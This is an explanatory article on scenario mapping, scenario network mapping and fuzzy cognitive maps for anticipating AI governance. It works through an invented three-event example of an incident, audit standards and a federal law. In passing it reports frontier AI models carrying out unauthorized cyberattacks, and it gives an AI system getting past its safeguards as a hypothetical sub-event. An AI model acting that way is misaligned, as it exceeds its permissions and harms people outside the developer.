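# Scenario mapping and scenario network analysis for anticipating AI governance

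## Scenarios, forecasts and the reason for linking scenarios in a network

Planners use scenario mapping to study the future. They write many short scenarios and connect them with arrows that show which developments could lead to which. The method grew out of scenario planning, which armed forces, companies and governments have practised since the 1950s and which usually produces three or four separate stories. Since 2019, researchers have proposed such maps for advanced artificial intelligence. The maps may also help with AI governance (the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI), because the people who write those rules have to prepare for events with hardly any precedent.

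### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast gives the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date, such as a 30 per cent chance that Congress will pass a particular bill before the end of 2028. Once the date has passed, anyone can compare the forecast with what happened. A scenario describes a possible course of events or a possible future state, and need not carry a probability. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) draw on a Swedish typology in which a forecaster asks "What will happen?" and someone exploring scenarios asks "What can happen?"

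Herman Kahn, the American strategist who brought the word "scenario" into planning, and his co-author Wiener defined it in 1967 as a "hypothetical sequence of events leading to a possible future" (quoted in Spaniol and Rowland, 2018, *The Scenario Planning Paradox*). In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found broad agreement that a scenario is set in the future, refers to outside forces, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set of alternatives. AI 2027, a month-by-month story of AI progress published in 2025, barely meets the last condition because it has only two endings.

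A scenario can deserve attention and still be improbable, which readers overlook when they treat a vivid one as a prediction. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Each further uncertain detail lowers it.

People who work on AI governance need both scenarios and forecasts. Statistical forecasters rely on a series of past cases, which doesn't exist for many of the events in question. For example, the United States has never had a binding federal law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), so nobody can count how often given conditions lead to such a law.

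The causes also interact. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), frontier models had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and members of both parties were drafting bills. An incident can change public opinion, which can lead Congress to act, and state laws add further pressure.

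Policy also changes the events that people are trying to forecast. If legislators respond to a forecast of a serious incident by requiring outside audits, the audits may prevent the incident, and the forecast will then look wrong even though it was useful. A probability helps a policymaker judge how urgent a danger is, but to see where a new rule would make a difference, she also needs an account of how one event could lead to another.

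### Three schools of scenario work

*The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts scenario methods into three schools. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* describes intuitive logics as based on plausibility, probabilistic modified trends on probability, and the French school on preference.

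Intuitive logics began with Kahn at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, and became famous through Pierre Wack's work at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. A group discusses the forces driving change and writes a few internally consistent stories about them. Wack wanted managers to question their own picture of reality. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, notes that Wack's team wrote two futures for international oil to the year 2000 without giving probabilities, whereas Ian Wilson's team at General Electric wrote four for the American consumer market by 1980 and attached intuitive probabilities to them. Wilson and Wack also replaced Kahn's sequences of events with descriptions of alternative end states, regardless of the steps leading to them. That change caused much of the later trouble with unconnected scenarios.

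Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon founded the school of probabilistic modified trends, which combines two quantitative techniques. In trend impact analysis, an analyst extends a past trend and picks an event that could disturb it. She then estimates when the event's effect would first show, peak and settle, and how large it would be at its peak and afterwards. The adjusted trend is the alternative scenario. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate the probability of each event on a list, then revise that estimate for the case where another event occurs. A computer uses these estimates to run many simulations and counts how often each event occurs.

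Gaston Berger, a philosopher and civil servant, and Bertrand de Jouvenel started the French school, *la prospective*. Its practitioners begin with the future that people prefer and ask what would have to change now to reach it. By the mid-1960s, Berger's centre was applying the approach to education, the environment, urbanisation and regional planning. Michel Godet later added software, including one program that removes impossible combinations of conditions and another that adjusts experts' probabilities until they satisfy the laws of probability. The French school therefore also uses calculation, and the boundaries between the schools are loose. A government that asks which laws would lead to safe AI is asking a question closer to Berger's than to Wack's.

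### The two-by-two matrix

Most organisations that write scenarios now use a simplified form of intuitive logics, which the consultant Peter Schwartz popularised in his 1991 book *The Art of the Long View*. List (2007), in *From scenario planning to scenario network mapping*, calls it the critical uncertainties method and sets out five steps:

1. List the trends and situations likely to affect the organisation or issue.
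2. Sort them twice: critical or not critical, fairly certain or uncertain.
3. From the group that is both critical and uncertain, choose the two most important. (Some planners choose three.)
4. Treat each as an axis with two opposite ends, and cross the axes to make four quadrants.
5. Write a scenario for the outer corner of each quadrant, leaving out any corner whose conditions contradict each other.

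The two-by-two matrix spread because it is easy to teach and its results are easy to remember. It also needs no specialist, which matters because List estimates that there are only a few hundred in the world. But it focuses on two uncertainties and leaves everything else in the background. Bishop and colleagues point out that five uncertainties with three possible values each already give 243 combinations, of which a two-by-two matrix could show only a small fraction.

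List illustrates the method with scenarios that Doug Randall published in 1997 about the internet in 2000. Randall's axes were interactive versus passive computing and mass versus minority use.

| | Mass use | Minority use |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | "Web Worlds": popular entertainment, such as multi-player games | "Wild wild web": chaotic and lawless, so that many people stay away |
| Passive | "Crumbling walls": content merges with media, like television programmes online | "Nano-segmentation": information for specialised minority interests |

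All four of Randall's possible futures came true at once. Some people played games together online while others looked up facts on obscure subjects. In List's reading, the four scenarios turned out to be a way of classifying what happened within a single future.

The case is a valid but limited warning. List was arguing for his own alternative, and he chose this example because it had a short time span and clear-cut possibilities. He concedes that most scenario exercises have less clear outcomes. The choice of axes was also partly responsible. Some users could watch passively while others played games, so the quadrants were not mutually exclusive. An axis such as "Congress passes a law by 2028, or does not" would have avoided this problem. But many of the uncertainties that planners care about resemble Randall's, because both ends can be true in different places or for different people.

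### From separate stories to a network

List turned to networks because of two complaints about conventional scenarios, both taken from earlier critics. One is that the scenarios are not connected. A reader of Randall's four quadrants cannot tell whether one scenario would help bring about another or hinder it. This gap is serious in work on AI. If a planner puts a severe incident in one scenario and a strict new law in another, she hides the most likely link between them, which is that the incident leads to the law.

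The other complaint is that the method is slow. Shell took more than a year to develop a set of scenarios, according to List, and planners can hardly revise such a set without starting again when circumstances change unexpectedly. AI policy changes too quickly for this. In the last four months of 2026 alone, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Trump, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress.

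List's answer was scenario network mapping, a workshop method in which participants write many more scenarios in much less detail and link them. They can then replace one small scenario without changing the rest, and they need not assume that only one will come true. This argument is sound, but it does not establish whether organisations keep their maps up to date.

Linking was not wholly new either. Kahn's scenarios were chains of events from the start, and Bishop and colleagues describe divergence mapping, a 1976 technique in which planners arrange up to 22 events in four time bands and connect earlier events to later ones. The complaints apply far more to methods that describe end states than to scenario work as a whole.

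Mathematicians call a network of this kind a directed graph. It consists of points, called nodes, connected by arrows. In a scenario map, a node stands for a scenario, an event or a technology. An arrow from X to Y means that X, if it happens, makes Y more or less likely, though Y need not follow. The arrow doesn't show the strength or date of the effect unless somebody adds it. A series of arrows leading from node to node is a path. A path can return to its starting point, as when incidents bring stricter laws, which then make incidents rarer. Only some methods allow such loops.

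Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI), gave the family its name. For them a scenario mapping technique has two properties:

- it sets no limit on the number of scenarios;
- it represents the scenarios as a network, in a directed graph.

According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, traditional methods usually produce two to eight scenarios, and List's method usually produces 30 to 50. Their purpose was technical. In 2009, a workshop of 13 experts had tried to draw a roadmap to human-level AI but produced only a loose set of milestones, and Gruetzemacher and Paradice hoped a proper graph would do better. They acknowledge that planners normally use these techniques to study the economic and social forces around a technology, and seldom its components. Governance is therefore closer to the techniques' normal use than the task for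 which Gruetzemacher and Paradice recommended them. Gruetzemacher also proposed judgmental distillation mapping, a technique for condensing forecasts and expert judgement into one map with dated probabilities.

"Scenario network analysis" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Here it means any analysis of a scenario map, including following its paths, finding clusters, checking which combinations are consistent, or passing probabilities along the arrows.

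### A small example

Three events make a map small enough to work through by hand. The horizon is the end of 2028.

- I: another serious incident traced to a frontier AI system. It counts if people or organisations outside the developer suffer harm and a public investigation attributes the harm to such a system.
- A: accepted audit standards exist. This counts if outside auditors have a published standard for examining frontier systems, and both the leading developers and the US government recognise it.
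- S: a binding US federal law on frontier AI. It counts if a statute is in force that places enforceable duties on the developers. Voluntary accords, executive orders, state laws and limits on chip exports do not count.

The word "another" in I reflects the cyberattacks that AP mentions. On A, the September 2026 accord provides for internal and external auditors, but only voluntarily. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Senator Maria Cantwell's proposals include independent audits before release and safety standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

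S had not happened by early December 2026. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking one frontier safety bill, the FRONTIER Act. On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus on what a final law might contain. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes, and the president can veto whatever passes.

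The map has two arrows, from I to S and from A to S. An incident could push Congress to act, and a law that requires audits is easier to write once auditors agree on what to examine. This is a simplification. A statute could order that standards be written, which would reverse the second arrow, and an incident could speed up work on standards, which would add a third arrow, from I to A. For now, the example assumes that I and A are independent.

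Every number in the example is invented, to keep the arithmetic easy, and none is a forecast. I has a probability of 60 per cent and A of 40 per cent. The probability of S depends on both:

| Does I happen? | Does A happen? | Invented probability of S |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Yes | No | 30% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| No | No | 10% |

With these figures, accepted standards raise the chance of a law by 20 percentage points if an incident occurs and by only 10 if none does. A single forecast for S would not show that difference.

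## Scenario network mapping: building a map in workshops

Dennis List, then at the University of South Australia, designed scenario network mapping (SNM) so that people with a stake in an issue could draw large maps of events together. His doctoral thesis, *Scenario network mapping* (List, 2005), reviewed 15 scenarios for the year 2000 and set out criteria that a method for studying the future should meet. He developed SNM through action research, in which a researcher tries out a procedure with its users and improves it along the way.

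### The four workshops

Scenario network mapping brings together about 20 people, from the widest possible range of stakeholder groups, for four half-days. They need no experience of scenario planning. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, outline List's workshop manual, which they later adapted to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person). The first half-day covers the past and present. Participants discuss unfinished business and what they are proud of or sorry about, and they map the stakeholders. List begins in the recent past because people can be uncertain even about the present. In AI policy, for example, one participant might see the accord of September 2026 as a working system of oversight and another might see it as a gesture. The group can use both accounts as starting points without settling which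 is right.

Participants then work forward from each account of the present by drawing a futures wheel. They write the present situation in the middle of a sheet, its possible consequences around it, and the consequences of those in an outer ring.

Next they work backward, which planners call backcasting. They choose a few pathways, each with an endpoint at the target date, and trace each one back to the present by asking what would have to happen beforehand. When List used the method with a group of service clubs, participants proposed three pathways: minimal change, a business-like rationalisation, and a transformation in which the clubs reapplied their original purpose. The endpoints were similar, and so were the participants' views of the present, but the routes between them were quite different, so these futures would have been hard to tell apart by their end states alone.

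Finally, participants fill in the map with event trees. List adapted these from a planning method of the German aid agency GTZ, in which the trunk stands for a social problem, the roots for its causes and the branches for its effects. List replaced the problem with a possible event. His trees don't include probabilities, unlike the event trees that safety engineers use to calculate the risk of an accident. He argued that nothing happens for a single reason and that an event rarely has only one outcome, so a tree should have several roots and branches. Some roots are prerequisites that must all be in place, which List compares to the military idea that a successful attack requires opportunity, capability and intention.

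The roots of a tree for S, the federal law on frontier AI, could include a serious incident, accepted audit standards, 60 Senate votes and a willing president. The branches could include new work for auditors, lawsuits by developers and a dispute over whether state laws still apply. Participants place each tree where it seems most relevant, or where it would cause the most trouble for the organisation they are studying. Two trees join wherever a branch of one is a root of the other.

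A group usually collects about 200 events, which List found too many for people to understand. Participants therefore merge them into 40 or 50 larger scenarios, each containing four or five events on average.

Even the smaller map has more possible links than a group can examine. Forty-five scenarios give 45 × 44 = 1,980 possible arrows, counting each direction separately. At one minute per arrow, checking them all would take 33 hours, about twice the length of the workshops, so participants draw the arrows that occur to them. If two scenarios have no arrow between them, they may not affect each other, or nobody may have considered the pair.

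### Scenarios inside scenarios

Participants can merge events and separate them again because of what List calls the holonic principle. The writer Arthur Koestler used the word "holon" for anything that is both a whole and a part. In *Three Maps for Navigating the Ocean of Alternative Futures*, List (2003) gives the example of the bombing of Hiroshima, which was an event in its own right and also part of the Second World War. In SNM, each scenario is at once a whole, a part of a larger scenario and a set of smaller ones.

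I, the serious incident in the three-event example, comes apart into four smaller events:

- a frontier AI system gets past its safeguards;
- people or organisations outside the developer suffer harm;
- a public body opens an investigation;
- the investigators attribute the harm to the system.

I could also be part of a larger scenario, such as the failure of voluntary safety commitments.

Splitting I into its parts can change the map. Congress might pass a law as soon as the harm becomes public, months before the investigators reach a conclusion. On the three-event map, that law would appear to have passed without an incident, because I does not count until the investigators attribute the harm. A group that cares about timing should therefore draw an arrow from the harm to S. The holonic principle includes no rule for when to stop splitting, and each of the four events has parts of its own,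 so participants have to judge where further detail would affect a decision.

### The layers under the events

Once the network exists, participants examine its arrows. For an arrow from X to Y, they ask how X would lead to Y, which group could make that happen, by what means, and why. Their answers form a layer of motives and intentions beneath the events. They then ask where the motives come from, and those answers form a bottom layer of worldviews, values and perceptions, including mistaken ones. The lower layers usually have fewer items, because one group's motive can lie behind many events. List took the idea of layers from causal layered analysis, a method by the futurist Sohail Inayatullah.

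The layers reflect List's view that events in human affairs seldom cause one another directly. He allows for exceptions, such as an earthquake that causes a tsunami, but argues that most events lead to others through people's responses. His example is the attacks of 11 September 2001, which made many Americans fear another large attack on their homeland. That fear set political processes in motion, which led to the war in Afghanistan and to sporadic attacks on mosques in the United States. An arrow straight from the 11 September attacks to the war would leave out the fear, which also helps explain the attacks on mosques.

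AI doesn't fit this view perfectly. If a frontier system carries out a cyberattack that nobody ordered, a human group's motives don't fully explain the harm, and the event partly resembles List's earthquake. The arrow from I to S fits better, because a law requires legislators to respond.

In 2003, List used four levels, though he called the number arbitrary. Events change constantly, intentions every few years, values over perhaps ten years, and worldviews about once in a generation. Worldviews, the deepest level, change slowly because people find it hard to alter their way of thinking even when they want to. Substantial change comes only with a new generation, which forms its own values as it grows up.

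The slower layers help participants think of new events. A motive that lasts for years and explains several arrows will probably lead to other actions. For each motive, participants can ask what else the group might do because of it and add the important answers to the map.

List also made the stronger claim that because the deeper levels change slowly, people can know the general direction of the future, though not its details. His own example of the 2001 attacks, which he says reached the deepest level directly, counts against this. A stable worldview can also support opposite actions. Someone who distrusts concentrated power may want a law to restrain AI companies, or may oppose it because it strengthens the government.

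The three-event example has a horizon of the end of 2028. By List's figures, values and worldviews normally change little in two years, so participants can treat them as fixed and concentrate on intentions, which may well change in that time.

### The three-event example with actors and motives

A workshop might fill in the two arrows of the example as follows. The entries are invented, like the probabilities given earlier.

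| | Incident to law (I → S) | Standards to law (A → S) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could make the link? | Members of Congress from both parties | Auditors, standards officials and leading developers |
| By what means? | They hold hearings and revise an existing bill | They offer a standard that a bill can cite, and developers drop their objections |
| Why? | Voters are alarmed, and members fear blame for the next incident | Auditors want the work, and developers prefer one federal rule to many state rules |
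| What worldview lies behind this? | Government should protect people from dangerous products | Practitioners understand technical rules better than politicians do |

Neither column includes the president, although he could veto the bill in either case. Participants would have to ask why he would sign it. If they couldn't think of a motive, they would have found a weakness in both arrows.

Suppose that someone from the insurance industry joins the group and proposes a fourth event, R, in which large insurers refuse to cover frontier developers that have not passed an outside audit. Another incident would give insurers a reason to do this, because they want to avoid losses. Developers that need insurance would then have a reason to agree on a standard. The group adds one node and two arrows, from I to R and from R to A. It can leave the rest of the map unchanged, including the actors and motives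 on the original arrows.

The addition creates another path from an incident to a law, I → R → A → S, which does not depend on alarmed voters. It also means that I and A are no longer independent, because an incident now makes accepted standards more likely. SNM maps are easy to revise partly because they contain no probabilities. On a map with probabilities, anyone who had given A a single figure of 40 per cent would now need two, one for the case with an incident and one for the case without.

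If insurers show no sign of acting this way, the group can remove R and its two arrows. This restores the original map, in which I and A are independent.

### Three applications

In *Scenario network mapping*, published in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, List (2007) demonstrated the method with a case study of the war in Iraq, then in its fifth year. The war suited the method because many groups with different motives were affecting one another. The case study can show how to apply the method to a complicated conflict, but only a comparison with events after 2007 could show whether the map was a good guide to the war.

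At the University of Auckland, Idil Gaziulusoy adapted List's method for companies, and she published the adaptation as a journal article with Carol Boyle and Ron McDowall in 2013. In her doctoral thesis, *System innovation for sustainability* (2010), she set out to connect the decisions of product development teams with the much larger changes that a sustainable society would require. Participants studied the risks to society and described distant futures in which people had dealt with those risks. They then mapped alternative innovation paths from the present to those futures.

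Gaziulusoy tested and improved the method in fieldwork. Gaziulusoy, Boyle and McDowall report in *System Innovation for Sustainability at Product Development Level* that participants found it worthwhile for their companies and effective in bringing sustainability into product decisions. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the participants were potential users or facilitators of the method, and their opinions cannot show whether another method would have helped them as much.

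Gruetzemacher and Paradice later wrote that the extension had shown excellent results for forecasting, but the evaluation by Gaziulusoy's participants does not support this. The participants judged how useful the method was for planning, and their maps led to futures they wanted, whether or not those futures were likely.

Gaziulusoy also identified a trade-off between the time and cost of the workshops and the depth of the results. The long time horizon was another difficulty, because companies plan for only a fraction of the time that such changes in society take. For AI governance, the time needed to get deep results is probably the more serious problem, because senior officials and engineers are unlikely to give up several days.

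Gruetzemacher and Paradice adapted SNM to map the technical paths to AGI. They wanted a method that could accommodate disagreement. At the 2009 roadmap workshop, the experts had tended to argue for the routes that suited their own research, and the organisers could not get them to agree on a common direction. In a network, participants can include all the routes. The proposed sessions last about 16 hours altogether and can fit into two days:

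- **Present technologies (3 hours).** Groups list recent milestones in AI research, vote on them with stickers and draw event trees for the most important.
- **Paths to AGI (5 hours).** Participants describe different visions of how AGI could arise. One group works forward from current technologies, while another works backward from the visions.
- **Connections (5 hours).** Participants link the trees with ribbon, vote on what matters most, condense the map and fill in gaps.
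- **Milestones (3 hours).** After another vote, participants settle the map and add a layer of milestones by which researchers could recognise progress.

This version leaves out much of what would make SNM useful for governance. Its nodes are technologies and milestones, whereas List's are events. It also omits List's fourth workshop, in which participants examine influences, stakeholders, visions and worldviews. The resulting map could show which technologies might lead to AGI, but not who might build them or why. Anyone using it for AI policy would have to add these elements back.

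Gruetzemacher and Paradice drew on one development workshop with early-career AGI researchers, a large majority of whom found it illuminating and very valuable. Their paper illustrates the expected result with a generic diagram rather than the group's own map. They recommend more development workshops. A group needs at least 10 experts for diversity, but larger groups take longer and can become chaotic, so they recommend 15 to 20. They also strongly recommend a second facilitator when the group divides to work forward and backward. Somebody may have to draw the finished map by hand, because no software could do it in 2019.

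Gruetzemacher's doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020), developed and demonstrated two new scenario mapping techniques within a wider forecasting framework. He considered such techniques well suited to transformative AI (AI able to reshape society dramatically) because they can include many possible technologies. But neither a demonstration nor participants' enthusiasm can show whether AI research will follow the paths on a map.

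### What planners gain and what they give up

Besides its breadth, SNM has the advantage that a group can record disagreements without resolving them. Voting can undo some of that advantage. Gruetzemacher and Paradice hope their workshops will reveal blind spots, but participants use votes to decide what to remove. An event that only one person understands will attract few votes, even though it may be something the others have overlooked. A facilitator could reduce this risk by keeping a list of everything the group removes.

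The map also depends on who attends. List recommends inviting more groups because he expects this to produce a more comprehensive structure, and the example of the insurer supports him. But with only 20 places, a workshop on AI governance could hardly represent every group of developers, auditors, legislators, state officials, insurers, foreign governments and members of the public. The layers make this problem worse because participants have to supply the motives of people who are absent. Officials from a rival government will seldom attend, for example, so the other participants will record their own guesses about what those officials want.

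Participation also makes the map harder to revise. A facilitator can add a new event in minutes, but the other participants have not agreed to the change. Consulting them means bringing 20 people together again, but if she keeps revising the map without them, it will gradually come to reflect her views rather than the group's.

List reduces the size of the maps by merging events, but 40 or 50 scenarios are still a lot for a reader who did not attend the workshops. The holonic principle helps somewhat, since a facilitator can present a few large scenarios and expand only the one a reader needs to examine.

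The lack of probabilities is the most serious drawback for policymakers. On the map with insurers, a reader can see two paths from an incident to a law, but cannot tell which is more likely or whether either is likely. List offers a partial reply. In 2003 he accepted that people can place uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, but thought they could not express the amount precisely. In 2007 he added that rigour implies comprehensiveness, which nobody can achieve when anticipating the future, except at a trivial level.

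He is right that no map can include everything, but an imprecise probability can still be useful. An official deciding whether to pay for work on audit standards would benefit from knowing whether the chance of a federal law is closer to 10 per cent or 50 per cent, even if nobody could justify choosing 30 per cent over 35. She could use the workshop to find the events that matter and then ask forecasters how likely those events are.

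## Causal maps and fuzzy cognitive maps

Planners can add information to the arrows of a map without assigning probabilities. The simplest addition is a plus sign, which means that more of one thing leads to more of another, or a minus sign, which means that it leads to less. Political scientists used signed arrows in the 1970s to study how officials reasoned. In the 1980s the engineer Bart Kosko replaced the signs with numbers, so that a computer could work out what a whole map implied.

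### Signed arrows

Gruetzemacher and Paradice trace the term "cognitive map" to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who used it in a 1948 paper on rats and people. Axelrod's *Structure of Decision* (1976) used the term for a diagram of a decision maker's stated beliefs about a problem, and applied such diagrams in five policy areas. To make one, a researcher goes through a politician's statements and draws an arrow for each causal claim. If a senator argues that strict rules drive AI companies abroad, the researcher draws an arrow with a plus sign from "strict rules" to "companies leaving". The arrow records the senator's belief, which may be mistaken.

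The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows, so a path with an odd number of minus signs is negative. Suppose a group adds O, industry opposition to a federal law, to the three-event map. The arrow from I to S is positive, but after an incident developers might also fear a harsh law and lobby harder against it. That gives a positive arrow from I to O and a negative one from O to S, so the path through O is negative. The incident now helps the law through one path and hinders it through another, and the signs alone don't determine which effect is larger.

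### How a fuzzy cognitive map works

Kosko gave each arrow a weight between −1 and +1 and each node a value between 0 and 1. He called the result a fuzzy cognitive map, because its causes and events can be matters of degree. His first map, published in 1986, dealt with stability in the Middle East and drew on a newspaper article by Henry Kissinger.

Osoba and Kosko (2019), in *Beyond DAGs*, set out the rule for updating a node:

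next value of a node = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the current values of the nodes that point to the node being updated, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights on their arrows. The squashing function f keeps the result between 0 and 1. The simplest choice is an on-off rule that gives 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. A common smooth choice is the logistic function, f(sum) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c × sum)), where a larger c makes the curve steeper. A computer updates every node at once, uses the new values as the next inputs, and continues until the values settle or start to repeat. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* (2026) describes these maps as recurrent neural networks with built-in meaning. Recurrent neural networks also feed their results back in as inputs, but each node in a fuzzy cognitive map stands for something a person has named.

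For the example, let the weights on the arrows to S be +0.6 from I, +0.3 from A and −0.5 from O, and leave out the arrow from I to O. Like the earlier figures, these are invented. An incident has happened (I = 1), accepted audit standards do not exist (A = 0), and industry opposition is moderate (O = 0.5). The sum for S is:

(0.6 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) + (−0.5 × 0.5) = 0.35

With c = 1, the logistic function turns 0.35 into 0.59. With c = 5 it gives 0.85, and the on-off rule gives 1.

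### Why the values are not probabilities

A value of 0.59 is an activation level, which measures how strongly the other nodes activate S under the chosen rule. It does not mean that Congress has a 59 per cent chance of passing the law. The three results came from the same beliefs about incidents, standards and opposition, and differ only because they use different squashing functions. Nobody has measured which function suits Congress.

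The logistic function also gives 0.5 whenever the sum is zero, so S is still half active when there is no incident, no standard and no opposition. Anyone who read this as a probability would conclude that a law has an even chance of passing when no factor favours it.

Osoba and Kosko explain that probability concerns whether an event occurs, while fuzziness concerns the degree to which it occurs. Degrees suit O, because opposition can be weak or strong, but not S as the example defines it, because a statute is either in force or not. A group could replace S with "momentum in Congress for a law", which comes in degrees, but the group could then no longer check the result by looking for a statute.

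The weights are not conditional probabilities either, since they can be negative. Osoba and Kosko also point out that conditional probabilities do not generally multiply along a path. If an incident never led insurers to withdraw cover, multiplying along the path from the incident through insurers to Congress would give zero, even though Congress might still respond to the incident directly.

The steps do not correspond to fixed periods of time. Voters may react to an incident within days, while auditors may need two years to agree on a standard, but the basic rule updates both in the same step. More elaborate maps include time lags, which have to be estimated.

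The weighted sum can also misrepresent how causes combine. In the probability table for the original example, accepted standards raised the chance of a law by 20 percentage points after an incident and by 10 without one. The fuzzy map gives the following increases in S when A goes from 0 to 1 and O stays at 0.5:

| | After an incident | Without an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic function, c = 1 | 0.59 to 0.66 | 0.44 to 0.51 |
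| Logistic function, c = 5 | 0.85 to 0.96 | 0.22 to 0.56 |

With the gentler curve, standards matter about equally with or without an incident. With the steeper curve, they matter three times as much without one, which reverses the original assumption. This happens because the rule adds the influences together, and on the steep curve an incident pushes S so close to 1 that A can raise it little further. A group that believes standards help most after an incident would need to add a separate node for the combination of standards and an incident.

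Gruetzemacher and Paradice wrote that fuzzy cognitive maps can produce quantifiable forecasts. Osoba and Kosko make the more modest and more convincing claim that the maps predict patterns, meaning repeating sequences of events, rather than precise numbers.

### Directions and loops

The direction of an effect is more dependable than its size. If I changes from 1 to 0 while A and O stay the same, S falls from 0.59 to 0.44 on the gentle curve and from 0.85 to 0.22 on the steep one. Steepness changes the size of the fall but not its direction, because the logistic function always rises with the sum. This holds for a single step, but over many steps a loop can push a value first one way and then the other.

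An analyst can test a policy by holding a node at a fixed value while the rest of the map runs, which Osoba and Kosko call clamping. She could clamp A at 1 to represent a government that adopts and keeps an audit standard, then clamp it at 0 in a second run and compare the results.

Experts are also better at saying whether one factor increases or decreases another than at saying by how much. According to Osoba and Kosko, they are far more likely to agree on an arrow's sign than on its sign and weight together, and the same expert may give different weights on different days. This is one reason many maps use only the values −1, 0 and +1.

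These maps can include loops, which ordinary probability networks usually exclude. Osoba and Kosko illustrate such loops with a small map of dolphins and sharks. When a shark appears, the dolphins gather and flee. They tire and then rest, and the resting dolphins attract a shark. The four steps repeat indefinitely, a pattern mathematicians call a limit cycle.

A similar loop could connect incidents with the law. Suppose the spread of AI adds a constant +0.3 to the sum for I. An incident still affects the law with a weight of +0.6, and the law now affects incidents with a weight of −0.6. Leaving out A and O and using the on-off rule, the map runs as follows:

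| Step | Incidents | Federal law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | Off |
| 1 | On | Off |
| 2 | On | On |
| 3 | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | Off |

Step 4 is the same as step 0, so the sequence repeats. The law disappears at step 4 only because a node switches off when nothing is activating it, whereas a real statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or it expires. The cycle should therefore not be read as a prediction that AI law will come and go in waves. If the group adds an arrow from S to itself with a weight of +0.5, the law stays on, incidents stay off and the cycle ends.

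The waves also disappear, even without that extra arrow, if the analyst uses a logistic function. The values then settle at about 0.49 for incidents and 0.57 for the law when c = 1, and at about 0.33 and 0.73 when c = 5. The loop still deserves an official's attention, but she shouldn't plan for waves unless they also appear under other reasonable settings.

Osoba and Kosko made one such check on a larger map, based on the political scientist Graham Allison's account of the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war between a dominant power and a rising one, in this case the United States and China. When they replaced the map's fractional weights with −1, 0 and +1, it made similar predictions. The map led to war-like conflict from nearly 80 per cent of the possible starting conditions. Osoba and Kosko counted every starting condition as equally likely, so this figure is not the probability of war.

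These maps are also poor tools for explaining an outcome after it has happened. To find what could have produced a law, an analyst has to try many starting conditions and see which lead to it.

### Averaging the maps of several experts

Fuzzy cognitive maps from different experts are easy to combine. An analyst lists every node that any expert used, gives a weight of zero to each arrow an expert left out, and averages each arrow's weight across the experts. The result is always another fuzzy cognitive map, even when the experts' arrows form loops.

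But averaging can hide disagreement. One expert might give the arrow from A to S a weight of +0.6, because a standard makes a law easier to write. Another might give it −0.6, because Congress could decide that a voluntary standard makes a law unnecessary. The average is zero, the same as if both experts thought standards had no effect. A workshop using List's method could record both views. Osoba and Kosko mention adding an opposite for each node, such as "no federal law", so that every arrow can be positive. This stops the two views from cancelling out but doubles the number of nodes.

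Osoba and Kosko also cite a proof that the average converges to the average view of all such experts as the number sampled grows, provided they approximate a random sample. If most of these experts share a mistake about Congress, a larger sample will reproduce that mistake more closely.

### A fuzzy cognitive map of AI drawn by language models

In *The Agentic Leash*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) used large language models to draw a fuzzy cognitive map of AI's effects on society. Their source was a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* essay by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first listed the nouns in the text. It then kept those that could increase or decrease and had causal links with others. Finally, it gave each link between a pair of nouns a weight and quoted the words that supported it.

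The resulting map had 15 nodes and settled into a four-step cycle. Generative AI spreads and human knowledge grows, which helps leaders govern ethically but also brings dangers. People come to trust AI they do not understand, and misinformation spreads while education improves. Generative AI then becomes widespread again, this time without ethical leadership. Panda and colleagues argue that the essay's causal claims implied this cycle, although the essay did not mention it.

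They compared the method with a human reader on one paragraph of the essay, about AI systems that invent false information. The reader drew four nodes and five arrows, and Gemini drew five nodes and six arrows. Both maps produced the same two-step cycle on the four nodes they shared, in which AI systems spread misinformation online and then learn from it. The result is encouraging, but it rests on one reader and one paragraph.

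Another reason for caution is that Panda and colleagues report a negative arrow from "lack of citations" to "difficulty discerning truth". In the sentence they quote, the lack of citations makes truth harder to discern, so by their own definition the arrow should be positive. The error may be in the paper rather than in the map, but they also warn that language models often confuse positive and negative causes when they lack detailed instructions. A reversed sign is serious because the direction of an effect is what such a map can show most dependably.

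The choice of model also affected the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extracted 20 nodes from the same essay with the same instructions. When Panda and colleagues averaged the two maps, they got a map with 24 nodes, 52 arrows, and a two-step cycle that alternated between human knowledge and human understanding. A policymaker who read only the Gemini map would have seen waves in the use of generative AI, which are missing from that cycle.

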